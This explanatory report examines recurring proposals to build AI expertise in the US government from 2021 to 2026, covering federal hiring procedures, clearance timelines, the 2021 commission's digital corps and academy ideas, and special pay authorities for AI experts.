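# Building AI Expertise in the US Government: A Recurring National-Security Recommendation, 2021–2026

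## How the US government hires technical specialists

Since 2021, commissions, think tanks and presidents of both parties have urged the US government to hire more people who understand artificial intelligence. They mostly mean technical specialists who can build, test or independently judge AI systems, rather than staff who only use or buy them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, gave this advice in 2021. President Biden ordered a hiring surge in 2023, and President Trump's personnel office started its own programme in December 2025. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gives the usual reasons. It argues that only the government can assess AI systems for national-security purposes and coordinate classified findings across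 agencies. It adds that the government has to know what it is buying and should have someone on staff tracking where the technology is heading.

The same advice appears in reports about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though some definitions set a much lower bar. People who write about AGI also disagree about when it will arrive, who will build it and how dangerous it will be, so they look for measures that make sense whoever is right. They call a measure "no-regret" if it is worth taking in every future considered, and "low-regret" if it has little downside in the futures where it does not help. Hiring technical staff is often given both labels, though whether it deserves either is debatable.

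Acting on the advice means going through the federal civil service, which has rules of its own, some of them with roots in 1883.

### From vacancy to candidate list

A hypothetical machine-learning engineer has spent several years at an AI company, owns shares in it and has never worked for the government. A civilian agency wants her to test AI models, and some of the results will be secret.

The agency must first determine whether it may fill the job. An executive order of October 2025 requires a committee of senior officials in each agency to approve every vacancy, with exceptions for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, issues the instructions. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, by OPM director Kupor (2026), told agencies to set aside positions and payroll money for technology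 staff in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The manager and the human resources office then classify the job. They write down its duties, identify the skills needed, and assign the job a grade and one of OPM's occupational categories. Most white-collar federal jobs are on the General Schedule (GS), a pay scale with fifteen grades and a legal cap on salary. The grade sets the pay range, so the agency has largely decided the engineer's salary before she learns of the job. The same paperwork records how sensitive the position is, which determines how deeply investigators will look into her past.

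*Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises an invitation-only discussion held at Georgetown University in August 2024. Some participants said that agencies hire people to "do AI" without much direction, and that the recruits then drift into general IT work.

A technical specialist's job will belong to either the competitive service or the excepted service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025), about 1.2 million people held competitive-service jobs in September 2024, a majority of the federal workforce. Congress created the competitive service in the Pendleton Act of 1883 to end hiring by party loyalty and personal connection. Anyone eligible may apply, and the agency must compare applicants on their qualifications. Excepted-service jobs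 are those that a statute, the President or the Office of Personnel Management has exempted from those rules. A manager filling one of these jobs can recruit a particular engineer he or she already has in mind.

If the job is competitive, the agency posts it on USAJOBS, the government's vacancy site. Under OPM rules issued in May 2025, postings at GS-5 and above must include four essay questions, one of which asks how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities. Human resources staff then check whether each applicant is eligible (which usually requires US citizenship) and meets the minimum qualifications, and they rank the applicants against one another.

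Agencies used to rely heavily on applicants' self-ratings, often on a five-point scale, to rank them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) reports that 90% of competitive postings open to the public relied solely on a self-assessment questionnaire and a résumé review by human resources staff. This approach rewards confidence at least as much as skill, and it requires a personnel specialist to judge a machine-learning CV. The Chance to Compete Act, a 2024 law, was meant to change this, and OPM has since told agencies to stop ranking people by self-assessment and to use at least one technical or alternative assessment. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) lists a baseline of about 20% of positions using competency-based assessments in fiscal 2024 and a target of 100% by fiscal 2027.

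After scoring the candidates, the agency applies what OPM calls the "rule of many": it sets a cut-off and sends the hiring manager enough candidates above it to offer a real choice. Under veterans' preference, eligible veterans get five or ten extra points on a passing score, and a manager cannot simply pass over a veteran for a non-veteran who ranks no higher. The engineer, who never served, may therefore lose her place to someone with a slightly weaker technical score. Congress wrote the preference into law as an obligation to people who served, so OPM cannot remove it by itself.

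Direct-hire authority is the main way around the usual hiring process. Where OPM finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, it can let agencies skip rating, ranking and veterans' preference, though they must still advertise the job. In December 2023, OPM granted this authority for AI work, covering IT specialists, computer scientists and engineers, and management and program analysts (OPM 2024). It runs through 2028 (Mahmood). Kupor's 2026 guidance requires a technical or alternative assessment even for direct hires, so agencies cannot hire on a CV alone.

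### The offer, the shares and the investigation

The best recent guide to what agencies can pay technical specialists is Tech Force, the programme for early-career technologists that OPM launched in December 2025. In Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), Kupor expected most recruits to enter at GS-13 or GS-14, on about $130,000 to $195,000. AI companies pay several times as much. The General Schedule stopped at $195,200 in 2025, so recruits who start near the top of the Tech Force range have almost no room for a raise. Hague and colleagues heard complaints at Georgetown that agencies hire technologists at high grades to compete on pay, and that the recruits then stall early in their government careers.

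Federal ethics rules generally bar employees from working on official matters that would affect their own finances. An engineer who tests AI models and owns stock in an AI company may have to sell the stock or recuse herself from any work involving the company, and recusal could rule out much of the job. Mahmood thinks the prospect of selling deters many experts from industry.

Meanwhile, the engineer's background investigation begins. She fills in a long form about her past, investigators check it, and an adjudicator decides the outcome. The investigators usually come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon. A security clearance is an official finding, after such an investigation, that a person may see classified information. The levels that matter most here are Secret and Top Secret. Jobs without classified work can also require an investigation if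 the holder could do enough damage to public trust.

The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting, published the latest official times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Between April and June 2026, the investigation alone took an average of 57 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, and 82 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret. The projected time for the whole process, from the first request for information to the final decision, was about 82 days for moderate risk and 146 for high risk, compared with the council's targets of 40 and 75 days.

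Most people do not have to wait that long to start. An agency can make a preliminary determination from a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks, then let the recruit start work while the investigation continues. These determinations took 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones in the same quarter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that roughly 80% of workers who go through vetting start this way, although only about half of agencies had supplied data the quarter before. This may be of limited help to the imaginary engineer, who can come to the office but cannot do the secret part of the job unless the agency also grants interim access.

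All these numbers warrant some caution. GAO, Congress's watchdog, examined the clearance statistics for one quarter of 2024 and found that figures were inaccurate and incomplete, that the Pentagon's investigators had made a calculation error, and that nobody was measuring some of the time at the start of the process. Waits for contractors' staff are also far longer than the figures for the whole population. The trade site ClearanceJobs reported that a contractor's first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days in 2026. Adjudication took 126 of those days, longer than the investigation.

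### Where the time goes

The government's official hiring timeline, set out in OPM's older *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap*, has stages that add up to 80 days, which is still the target for fiscal 2026 and 2027.

| Stage | Who does it | Maximum days in OPM's model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the need, request the hire, review the job description | Manager, with human resources | 3 |
| Analyse the job and choose an assessment | Manager and human resources | 5 |
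| Write and post the announcement | Human resources | 2 |
| Receive applications | Human resources | 10 |
| Rate and rank applicants, issue the candidate list | Human resources | 16 |
| Interview and select | Manager | 15 |
| Tentative offer and acceptance | Human resources and security office | 3 |
| Start the background investigation | Human resources and security office | 10 |
| Official offer and acceptance | Human resources | 2 |
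| Entry on duty | Human resources | 14 |

The model has no separate line for the ethics review, and it includes only the days needed to start the investigation, not to complete it.

Actual hiring took 101 days on average in fiscal 2024, the latest year for which OPM gives a baseline. That number has been stubborn: FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* has it at 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, four days longer than in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists splits the average into 55 days from the hiring request to an accepted offer and 46 days from acceptance to the first day of work. In OPM's model, the steps up to an accepted tentative offer take 54 days and the rest take 26. So if both counts use the same acceptance, agencies run almost exactly on schedule until the candidate has agreed to come, and then lose about three weeks. (If the measured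 acceptance is the official offer, the loss after it is bigger still.)

Direct-hire authority may do little to speed up hiring, because the rating and ranking it skips belong to the part of the process that already runs roughly on schedule. Its main benefit may be that managers can choose engineers whom a standard screening might have ranked too low to be considered. But the averages for hiring time cover every kind of federal job, and the timeline for an AI post that requires a Top Secret clearance could be quite different.

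People who know the system disagree about which obstacle matters most. At the Georgetown discussion, one participant said that plenty of technologists want to work for the government but many drop out because hiring takes so long, and the others largely agreed. Mahmood, writing later, thinks direct hire has made selection easier and that attracting suitable candidates is the harder problem. Both could be right, since a junior engineer content with a GS-13 salary may give up in the fourth month of waiting, while a senior researcher at a leading lab may never apply. However, the Georgetown account rests on the impressions of anonymous invitees, and Mahmood has no count of the experts who did not apply.

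### Who can change what

Congress sets the pay scales and their ceilings, wrote veterans' preference and the competitive service into law, and decides each year how much agencies can spend on staff. It can also create exemptions for particular agencies or jobs.

OPM grants exceptions within the law. It writes the classification and qualification standards, authorizes direct hire for an occupation, places jobs in the excepted service, and approves larger bonuses or, for a few critical positions, pay above the usual maximum. It can also recruit for the whole government by screening applicants and giving agencies a shared list to hire from, but it cannot make an agency hire anyone on the list. In one such effort, OPM identified 3,529 screened candidates ready to hire, 1,829 of them in technology, but each still needed an agency with a vacancy and a budget.

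Agencies choose and pay their staff, and they often have more freedom in hiring than they use. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 26% of hiring managers in fiscal 2024 did not know about the hiring flexibilities available to them. The President can override much of the agencies' discretion. President Trump froze most civilian hiring on his first day back in office in January 2025, with exceptions that included national security, and the next month ordered a limit of one new hire for every four departures.

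The recurring proposals each act on a different part of the engineer's path:

- Hiring surges change the posting, rating and ranking. The government recruits for many jobs together, with direct-hire authority or a shared list, so that each agency does not have to run its own search.
- Special pay changes the offer. Mahmood, for instance, wants Congress to let agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each outside the normal pay range and hiring rules.
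- Academies and scholarships start years before the posting. The government pays for a student's education and gets a period of service in return. Under the existing CyberAI scholarship, graduates owe at least as much time as the scholarship lasted.
- Clearance reform shortens the investigation and adjudication, or lets people do more of the job before these end.
- Reserves and exchanges avoid the permanent job altogether. A special government employee can serve up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job, subject to ethics rules. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an expert to an agency, but an ordinary company cannot, so proposals for exchanges with industry try to fill that gap.

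Only some versions of these proposals include funding for salaries. Under Tech Force, for example, agencies pay the full salaries of the recruits they take, so Mahmood asks Congress for $50 million to cover a third of that pay.

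## The 2021 commission's digital corps and service academy

The most ambitious of these proposals came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, was about 750 pages long and contained more than 100 recommendations. Several commissioners told the House that the most urgent problem was the government's failure to recruit and keep people who understand AI.

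The commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, the official summary of the report's sixth chapter, called the shortage of technical people the greatest obstacle to meeting that date. The commission accepted that pay, slow hiring and even slower security clearances were problems, but it thought technologists stay away mainly because they expect, often rightly, that a government job will not let them do meaningful work with modern tools. At a House hearing that Federal News Network covered, Schmidt similarly said that the Pentagon staff he had spoken to left mostly for more interesting work elsewhere, not for money.

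This may well be true, but the evidence is thin. For support, the chapter cites conversations in May 2019 between the commission's staff and two groups: the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of technologists, and the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that Schmidt also led. The people in the Pentagon team and the people Schmidt met had already accepted government salaries, so they can't tell us much about engineers who looked at the pay scale and never applied.

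In a January 2021 draft of the chapter, NSCAI wrote that it had been unable to find any gap in the legal authorities for hiring digital staff. The Federation of American Scientists later found that about a quarter of hiring managers did not know what flexibilities they had, which also suggests that the law was not the problem.

### The case against leaving it to contractors

Some government leaders had told the commission that all this was unnecessary because agencies could never hire or train their own AI experts. They thought agencies should manage projects, look after the data and pay contractors to do all the development. The commission disagreed, and noted in the draft that it had not heard this argument from industry.

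The draft objects that an agency with no technical staff of its own gradually loses the ability to understand what it is buying, and ends up relying on contractors to judge the work of other contractors. It adds that a contractor is paid to fulfil the contract, and so has little reason to improve the wider system or to tell the client that the requirements were badly thought out. If most of an agency's experts are contractors, the people who know most about a decision have only a secondary role in making it.

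The commission expected contractors to keep a critical role, and its proposals don't require the government to build everything itself. The proposals support having enough people in-house to write sensible requirements and to notice when a product doesn't work. The chapter's summary does not give a number for how many people that takes.

### Corps, career fields and a reserve

In *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), NSCAI said that most of its personnel proposals worked within the existing system, and that it had "more ambitious ideas", including the Digital Corps, for places where the system fell short.

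The commission modeled the digital corps on the Army's Medical Corps. Doctors do not fit the Army's ordinary way of managing careers, so they have a corps with its own personnel policies, promotion guidelines, training and certificates. The commission wanted departments and some agencies to do the same for technologists. The agency would create the posts and direct the daily work, while the corps would recruit and train the technologists, set the standards they had to meet and manage their careers.

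The corps could also move people out of a post, which may be the most useful part of the design. Participants at Georgetown raised the problem of engineers ending up in general IT work. If that happened to an engineer in the corps, someone outside her office would be responsible for noticing and moving her.

To give a digital corps recognised careers to manage, the commission asked for new civilian job categories in software development, software engineering, knowledge management, data science and AI. It also wanted military career fields in software development, data science and AI, with separate tracks for managers and specialists so that good programmers could be promoted without giving up programming. Mignon Clyburn, a commissioner who had served on the Federal Communications Commission, told the House that the military's digital experts could not spend their careers in digital fields.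 She called this arguably the single most important issue holding back modernisation.

The commission proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps for people who would never take a full-time government job. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had set out the details eight months before the final report. Members would be special government employees and serve at least 38 days a year, the typical commitment of a military reservist (about two days a month plus two weeks). At that minimum, six or seven reservists would together work as many days as one full-time employee.

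The 2020 plan put the reserve under the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. OMB would appoint full-time "node" leaders, who would each recruit a team and find it projects. Agencies would pay for the projects, including the reservists' time. Members would have the same kind of job protection as military reservists, so employers could not fire them or hold them back for serving. The plan also offered each member up to $50,000 for training or student loans, and full university scholarships in return for five years in the reserve.

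The commission illustrated this with an imaginary node leader, Jennifer, whom the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ask for help. She sends four reservists for 14 days to update a database, and two more for ten days to teach staff how to manage data. These are useful jobs that people could realistically do in a few weeks a year. But testing a frontier AI model is very different work, and the reserve was poorly suited to it. Members would have to identify their own conflicts of interest and step aside. An engineer who still worked for an AI company would find this harder than the engineer in the previous section, who only owned shares in one.

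The commission asked Congress for $16 million over two years to start the reserve. That would have covered the full education benefit for 320 people, with nothing left for scholarships or administration.

### A West Point for civil servants

The commission thought recruitment would not be enough because there were too few technologists to recruit. It pointed to more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in the United States in 2020, against 71,000 new computer science graduates a year. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because it sets all open jobs against a single year's graduates and leaves out people who learned to program some other way. The commission believed the government would have to train some of its own people, and it wanted a new university to do it.

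The United States Digital Service Academy would be modeled on the five military service academies, but its graduates would be civil servants. Students would pay nothing for tuition, room or board. They would study for a degree in a technical field such as AI, cybersecurity or computational biology, and take a common core that included American history, government and law. They would intern at private companies in the summers after their first and third years, and at two government agencies in the summer after their second. They would apply for a security clearance in their second year so that everyone could graduate with at least a Secret clearance.

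Students who attended the first day of their third year would owe the government five years of service. In their fourth year, they would rank the departments and careers they wanted, and the academy would match them to vacancies. An interagency board would set a minimum and maximum number of placements for each agency. Graduates would start at GS-7, well below most Tech Force recruits, and could reach GS-11 by the end of the five years.

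The academy would be an independent federal body, so that no single department could run it for its own benefit. The interagency board would advise it, with help from a committee of technology leaders from companies and universities. Like other universities, the academy would need accreditation from a regional body and the state's approval to grant degrees. It could take private gifts as well as public money. NSCAI planned a first class of 500 and asked for $40 million over two years for administration, not including land and buildings.

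The obvious alternative was to expand existing scholarships. The best known is CyberCorps, the forerunner of today's CyberAI scholarship. IEEE-USA, a professional body for engineers, describes the terms as free tuition and $25,000 a year in exchange for up to three years of government service. The commission itself reported that CyberCorps had placed about 3,600 graduates in more than 140 government institutions since 2001, and that between 92% and 95% of graduates found a placement.

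The commission complained that existing scholarship programs were too small. CyberCorps produced an average of 275 graduates a year between 2015 and 2019. The commission said SMART, a similar Pentagon scholarship for science and engineering, produced 315 graduates a year, though the same memo elsewhere gives 315 as the number of scholarships awarded. Only about half of SMART's 2019 awards went to students in digital subjects.

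But the number of students alone does not require building a campus. Both scholarship schemes cost about $70,000 per student per year, so the government could support four classes of 500 students for $140 million a year. The commission did recommend more scholarships, but only 185 a year across the two schemes, at a cost of $13 million.

The commission wanted a single campus because it would foster a shared culture. Commissioner José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, said the commission had considered a network of existing universities. She told reporters that a network would have overlapped with CyberCorps and would not have produced the same leadership culture as a single institution, Federal News Network reported. The military academies supply only 15% to 20% of new junior officers, but their graduates hold a disproportionate share of senior posts, and the commission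 hoped for a similar effect on the civil service.

This is the strongest case for an academy, but it's hard to test. Military academy graduates join services in which officers share commissioning requirements and much of their training. The digital academy's graduates would have been spread thinly across every department, mostly under managers who had never heard of the academy. The culture might have survived that, but the commission was extrapolating from a very different kind of organisation.

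### Too late for 2025

Suppose Congress had authorised the academy in 2021. The commission and its members gave several timetables, and a four-year degree fixes the rest.

| Timetable | First class enters | First class graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Work's estimate of about a year to set up | 2022 | 2026 |
| The 2020 plan, with teaching from the start of the third year | 2023 or 2024 | 2027 or 2028 |
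| Clyburn's estimate of up to seven years to the first graduates | by 2024 | by 2028 |
| The final report's plan, with a first class three to five years after authorisation | 2024 to 2026 | 2028 to 2030 |

In every row of the table, the academy's first class graduates after 2025. Work nonetheless told reporters in March 2021 that the government could create the academy right away and that it would help the country become AI-ready by 2025. On his own timetable, the academy could have supplied at most summer interns by then. Its first graduates would have entered government at GS-7, and under the 2020 plan they would not have finished their five years of service until 2032 or 2033.

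The commission had set a four-year deadline for solving the problem, but the academy, the largest institution it proposed, would have taken at least five years to produce any graduates. It could still have been worth building for the 2030s, and Clyburn defended it as a way to create a steady stream of people. The reserve was meant to start much sooner, with five nodes running within nine months of a law passing.

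### Could agencies have used the graduates?

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who chaired the Senate's military personnel subcommittee, asked GAO to find out what federal technology leaders thought of an academy. GAO held a half-day online discussion with fifteen people in October 2021. GAO's *Digital Services* (2021) reports their views without attributing them to agencies. Twelve worked for the government, at agencies such as the Treasury, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration. None came from the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, the parts of government that most worried the commission.

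Demand for digital skills was high, and one participant's agency had more than 2,000 open positions that needed them. But agencies work within staffing limits, and participants said that an agency at or near its limit could not take academy graduates even with a bigger budget and would have to keep using contractors. They wanted agencies to estimate every year how many graduates they could take, and to do so before anyone set the academy's size.

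They also thought a master's degree, or perhaps a combined course of four or five years, might suit agencies better than a bachelor's, because agencies needed people who could lead projects. Two participants said that the lowest grade for digital staff was already GS-9, two grades above where the commission planned to start its graduates. One said that bringing someone on board took nine months on average. New staff also need mentors from inside the agency, and where contractors do most of the technical work, there are few employees to learn from.

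One participant described an agency that had hired AI specialists through the normal process but had not set up the technology or projects before they arrived. Most of them left because they did not have enough relevant work. This is a single account of one agency, but it matches the failure the commission had diagnosed and suggests that the order of the reforms matters. If an academy had sent 500 graduates a year into agencies like that one, many would have left for the private sector.

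The commission's chapter includes a section on giving technical staff better software, data and computing infrastructure. These recommendations were less striking than the proposal for a new national university, and they attracted less attention.

Scholarship programs also depend on vacancies. CyberCorps' high placement rate dates from years when agencies were hiring. Under the 2025 hiring freeze, its graduates were still obliged to work in government, but agencies outside the exempt fields could hire few of them. An academy would have had the same problem on a larger scale, because the interagency board could assign graduates to an agency but could not overrule a presidential freeze.

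### What Congress did with it

According to Federal News Network, Congress included 13 of the commission's recommendations, mostly on the scientific and technical workforce, in the defence authorisation act for 2021, the annual law that sets defence policy. But that act came before the final report, and the commission's larger proposals made less progress.

Gillibrand took up the academy proposal, arguing in the *Washington Post* in December 2021 for a government-funded university to train cyber and technology staff for the civil service (republished by Senator Gillibrand's office, 2022). That month's defence act required the Pentagon to report on whether a National Cyber Academy would work, but did not create one (Nextgov, *NDAA requires DOD to report on prospects for a ‘cyber academy’*, 2021). Senator Gillibrand's office (2021) presented the reporting requirement as a success, and it did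 keep the idea under consideration. But the subject had narrowed from digital skills in general to cybersecurity, and the Pentagon was now studying a school that the commission had wanted to keep independent of any department.

A year later, the plan no longer included a campus. Government Executive's *Gillibrand Ditches Military-Services Style Cyber Academy Idea for DOD Scholarship Program* (2022) described the replacement, a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" that would consist of scholarships at existing universities. Students could get up to five years of tuition, room and board, and would owe the Pentagon a year of work for each year of support. The defence secretary had to start the programme by autumn 2024. Its sponsors hoped for as many as 500 graduates a year, according to IEEE-USA, which warned that little would happen until Congress funded it.

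The program kept the word "academy" and, at least as a hope, the commission's class size. Otherwise it was close to the network of universities that the commissioners had considered and rejected, and it served only one department. It was arguably the better way to get technologists into the Pentagon, because it needed no site or accreditation and could support students who were already partway through a degree. But it gave up the shared culture that had been the main reason for wanting an academy.

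The programme is now called the Cyber Service Academy. In June 2026 the Department of War (2026) announced that 24 of its scholars would spend eight weeks looking for vulnerabilities in AI and satellite systems, in partnership with the National Security Agency. That number covers one summer project, not the whole programme, but the work is technical and close to what the commission had in mind.

The Digital Corps left mostly its name. In August 2021 the General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for other agencies, launched a US Digital Corps, which Kuang (2021), in *Introducing the U.S. Digital Corps*, presented as a new path into public service for early-career technologists. It's a fellowship, and it does not manage careers across a department as the Medical Corps does. It seems to work well at its own size. As Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever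 U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, reported, 71 fellows finished in the summer of 2026 after serving at 21 agencies, and 87% of them stayed on in full-time government jobs. (The figure covers those who finished, so it leaves out anyone who dropped out earlier.)

Progress on the new job categories was slow. In October 2021, participants in GAO's discussion still complained that OPM's categories did not cover the digital jobs they needed to fill. Two years later, OPM's direct-hire authority for AI work still relied on existing occupations. The civilian reserve reappeared in later proposals.

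Agencies also struggled to identify the digital workers they already had, which they needed to do for the government-wide review of missing digital skills in the first phase of the academy plan. In December 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had not fully defined its AI workforce or identified the people in it. The Pentagon therefore could not measure the talent shortage that the commission had described as the greatest impediment to being AI-ready by 2025.

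Cybersecurity is an older field with more established job titles, but its workforce counts are not much better. In a later review, GAO found that 22 of 23 agencies had partial or no data on part of their cyber workforce. The agencies reported at least 63,934 federal employees, costing $9.3 billion a year, and 4,151 contractor staff, costing $5.2 billion. These figures work out to about $1.25 million per contractor and $145,000 per employee, probably because agencies knew much more about what they paid contractors than about how many contractor staff they had.

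## Special pay authorities for AI experts

The 2021 commission did not think pay was the main reason technologists avoided government. In later proposals, think tanks emphasize pay more and ask Congress for new ways to pay AI experts above the General Schedule. But agencies already have several ways to do this. Congress created two of the most important, recruitment bonuses and critical position pay, in a 1990 federal pay law, and agencies have barely used critical position pay.

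### Bonuses, special rates and critical pay

Suppose the machine-learning engineer from earlier now has enough experience for a senior post. The simplest way to pay her more is to start her at a higher step within her grade. Each grade has ten steps, and an agency can start a recruit with superior qualifications at any of them. OPM's *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs* (2024), a guide for agencies hiring AI staff, also lists student loan repayments of up to $10,000 a year and $60,000 in total.

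A recruitment bonus is worth much more. An agency can normally offer a new employee 25% of her annual salary for each year she promises to stay, for up to four years. Since February 2026, agencies with a critical need have also been able to approve 50% a year themselves, as long as the total does not exceed one year's salary. Before that, they had to ask OPM for anything above 25%, and they seldom did, according to OPM's *Recruitment and Relocation Incentive Waivers* (2025).

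Agencies can pay retention bonuses to employees who seem likely to leave federal service, even if they have no other job offer. The limit is 25% of salary for an individual and 10% for each member of a group. OPM can raise the limit to 50%, but by law it can't delegate that decision to agencies. Mahmood also lists yearly awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval. The 2024 guide mentions no limit on how many people can get a bonus, so in practice the number depends on the agency's budget.

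Special rates, which need OPM's approval, raise the pay scale for a group of jobs that agencies struggle to fill. They might help a junior engineer, but the law caps them at $197,200 in 2026, according to OPM's *2026 special rates for certain law enforcement personnel* (2025). Ordinary General Schedule pay has the same cap, so special rates can't raise the pay of someone who has already reached it.

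Critical position pay is the main exception for individual experts. The job must require an extremely high level of expertise and be critical to an important mission, and the agency can pay only the extra amount needed to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. OPM must approve, after consulting the Office of Management and Budget. The law limits critical pay to 800 jobs across the government at a time. In 2025, OPM had authorised it for 65 positions, but agencies were using it for only 25 people, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). A year earlier they had used it for ten.

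Until August 2026, critical pay was normally limited to the second-highest rate (now $228,000) on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the most senior officials. An agency had to show "exceptional circumstances" to pay the top rate, now $253,100. To go higher, it had to show "rare circumstances" and get the President's written approval. OPM had never defined either phrase. In the Federal Register (2026), OPM reported that no agency had asked to exceed the top rate since OPM wrote those rules in 2008, and it partly blamed the rules. OPM has now made the top rate the normal limit and given its director the power to approve more.

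OPM may be right about the paperwork, but agencies also had little to gain from critical pay. They can put senior researchers in "scientific and professional" posts, which are outside the General Schedule and pay up to $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026). Someone at the top of that range would usually have gained nothing from critical pay.

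In May 2026, President Trump gave the first approval above the top rate, allowing up to 400 positions at salaries of up to $400,000. Kupor explained in OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) that the jobs are for investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals who will work on critical minerals and other supply chains. These jobs are not in AI, but they count towards the 800. If OPM grants all 400 and keeps the 65 earlier authorisations, 335 will be left for every other kind of expert.

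According to *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), the agency also reviews an engineer's critical pay rate every year and can cut it. She has no right to appeal if the agency warned her in advance that the rate could be cut.

### One offer in numbers

Suppose an agency in Washington offers the engineer the General Schedule maximum of $197,200 and the largest bonus the rules allow, 50% of salary a year for two years. The bonus adds $98,600 a year, so on paper she would earn $295,800.

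She won't receive all of it on time. A separate cap covers everything a General Schedule employee gets in a calendar year, including bonuses and awards. It equals the top Executive Schedule rate, which OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) gives as $253,100. Only $55,900 of her bonus fits under the cap each year, so at the end of two years the agency will still owe her $85,400. (She gets the rest later, but an AI company would not make her wait for it.)

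The cap also removes most of the February reform's value for someone at this salary. Under the old 25% limit, an agency could have given her a $49,300 annual bonus without asking OPM. Doubling that limit adds only $6,600 to what she can receive in the same year.

For comparison, the median software engineer at AI companies earns over $500,000, according to Mahmood. The figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay.

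| Offer in 2026 | Pay within the year | Share of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule ceiling, no bonus | $197,200 | 39% |
| Ceiling plus 50% bonus, ignoring the overall cap | $295,800 | 59% |
| Ceiling plus 50% bonus, under the overall cap | $253,100 | 51% |
| Critical position pay at the normal limit | $253,100 | 51% |
| Scientific post at $228,000 plus a bonus, under its higher cap | $292,300 | 58% |
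| Critical position pay at the rate for minerals staff | $400,000 | 80% |

The scientific post with a bonus pays more than critical pay at its normal limit, because agencies with certified appraisal systems apply a higher overall cap to these posts, equal to the Vice President's official salary.

The comparison is rough because pay figures on Levels.fyi usually include company shares, which can lose value, while the federal figures leave out the pension. But $500,000 is the median engineer's pay, and this engineer is senior, so her alternative may pay a good deal more.

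Either way, her pay gap is far larger than average. The Federal Salary Council found that federal employees earned on average 24.72% less than people in similar private jobs in 2024 (Government Executive, 2025). The engineer would earn at least 61% less at the General Schedule ceiling. She also shouldn't expect a raise soon, because President Trump announced a freeze on General Schedule pay for 2027 in August 2026, according to OPM's *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel*.

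### Homeland Security builds its own pay system

Some departments can set pay outside the General Schedule. The Pentagon's Highly Qualified Experts authority, which dates from a 2003 bill, lets the defence secretary hire a limited number of experts outside the usual hiring rules and pay them more than the regular range for comparable jobs. The Pentagon also has a Cyber Excepted Service, whose pay Congress separated from the General Schedule.

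Recent proposals treat both as precedents. Mahmood wants to copy the first, and *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, by the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the second. But neither proposal gives its precedent's salary ceiling or the number of people it has brought in, a strange omission when recommending that others follow it.

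Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019) described the Department of Homeland Security's plan for a Cybersecurity Talent Management System. The department would drop the General Schedule for these jobs and have more freedom to set duties, salaries and benefits. It would also simplify applications and judge applicants more on aptitude than on credentials. The system was supposed to start in early 2020.

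The DHS Cyber Talent Management System went live in November 2021, with a goal of 150 hires by the end of the following September. A month before that deadline, it had produced four, according to internal documents reported in Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022). Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) gave the total as of April 2023. The total had reached 189 by the time of FEDmanager's *Filling Critical Cyber Jobs Focus of House Hearing*, when only three parts of the department had access to the system.

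Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, conceded in ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* that the department had taken too long to launch the system after receiving the authority. The first hire alone took six months. Hysen also reported that 94% of recruits stayed for two years. That rate is encouraging, though it can cover at most 80 people, given how few the department had hired by April 2023. About half of the recruits were entry-level, so the system was a weaker test of whether better pay attracts senior people. Hysen planned to extend the system to AI and data science staff.

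The department's inspector general has since found that the system had brought in several hundred people since 2021, compared with an original estimate of 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*. The inspector general attributed the department's wider trouble hiring cyber, IT and AI staff to inconsistent practices between its components, complex clearance requirements and pay that still lagged the private sector.

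A general lack of planning does not seem to be the explanation. When GAO reviewed how five departments planned their cybersecurity workforces, it found that Homeland Security fully met 14 of 15 practices, while none of the other four fully met more than five.

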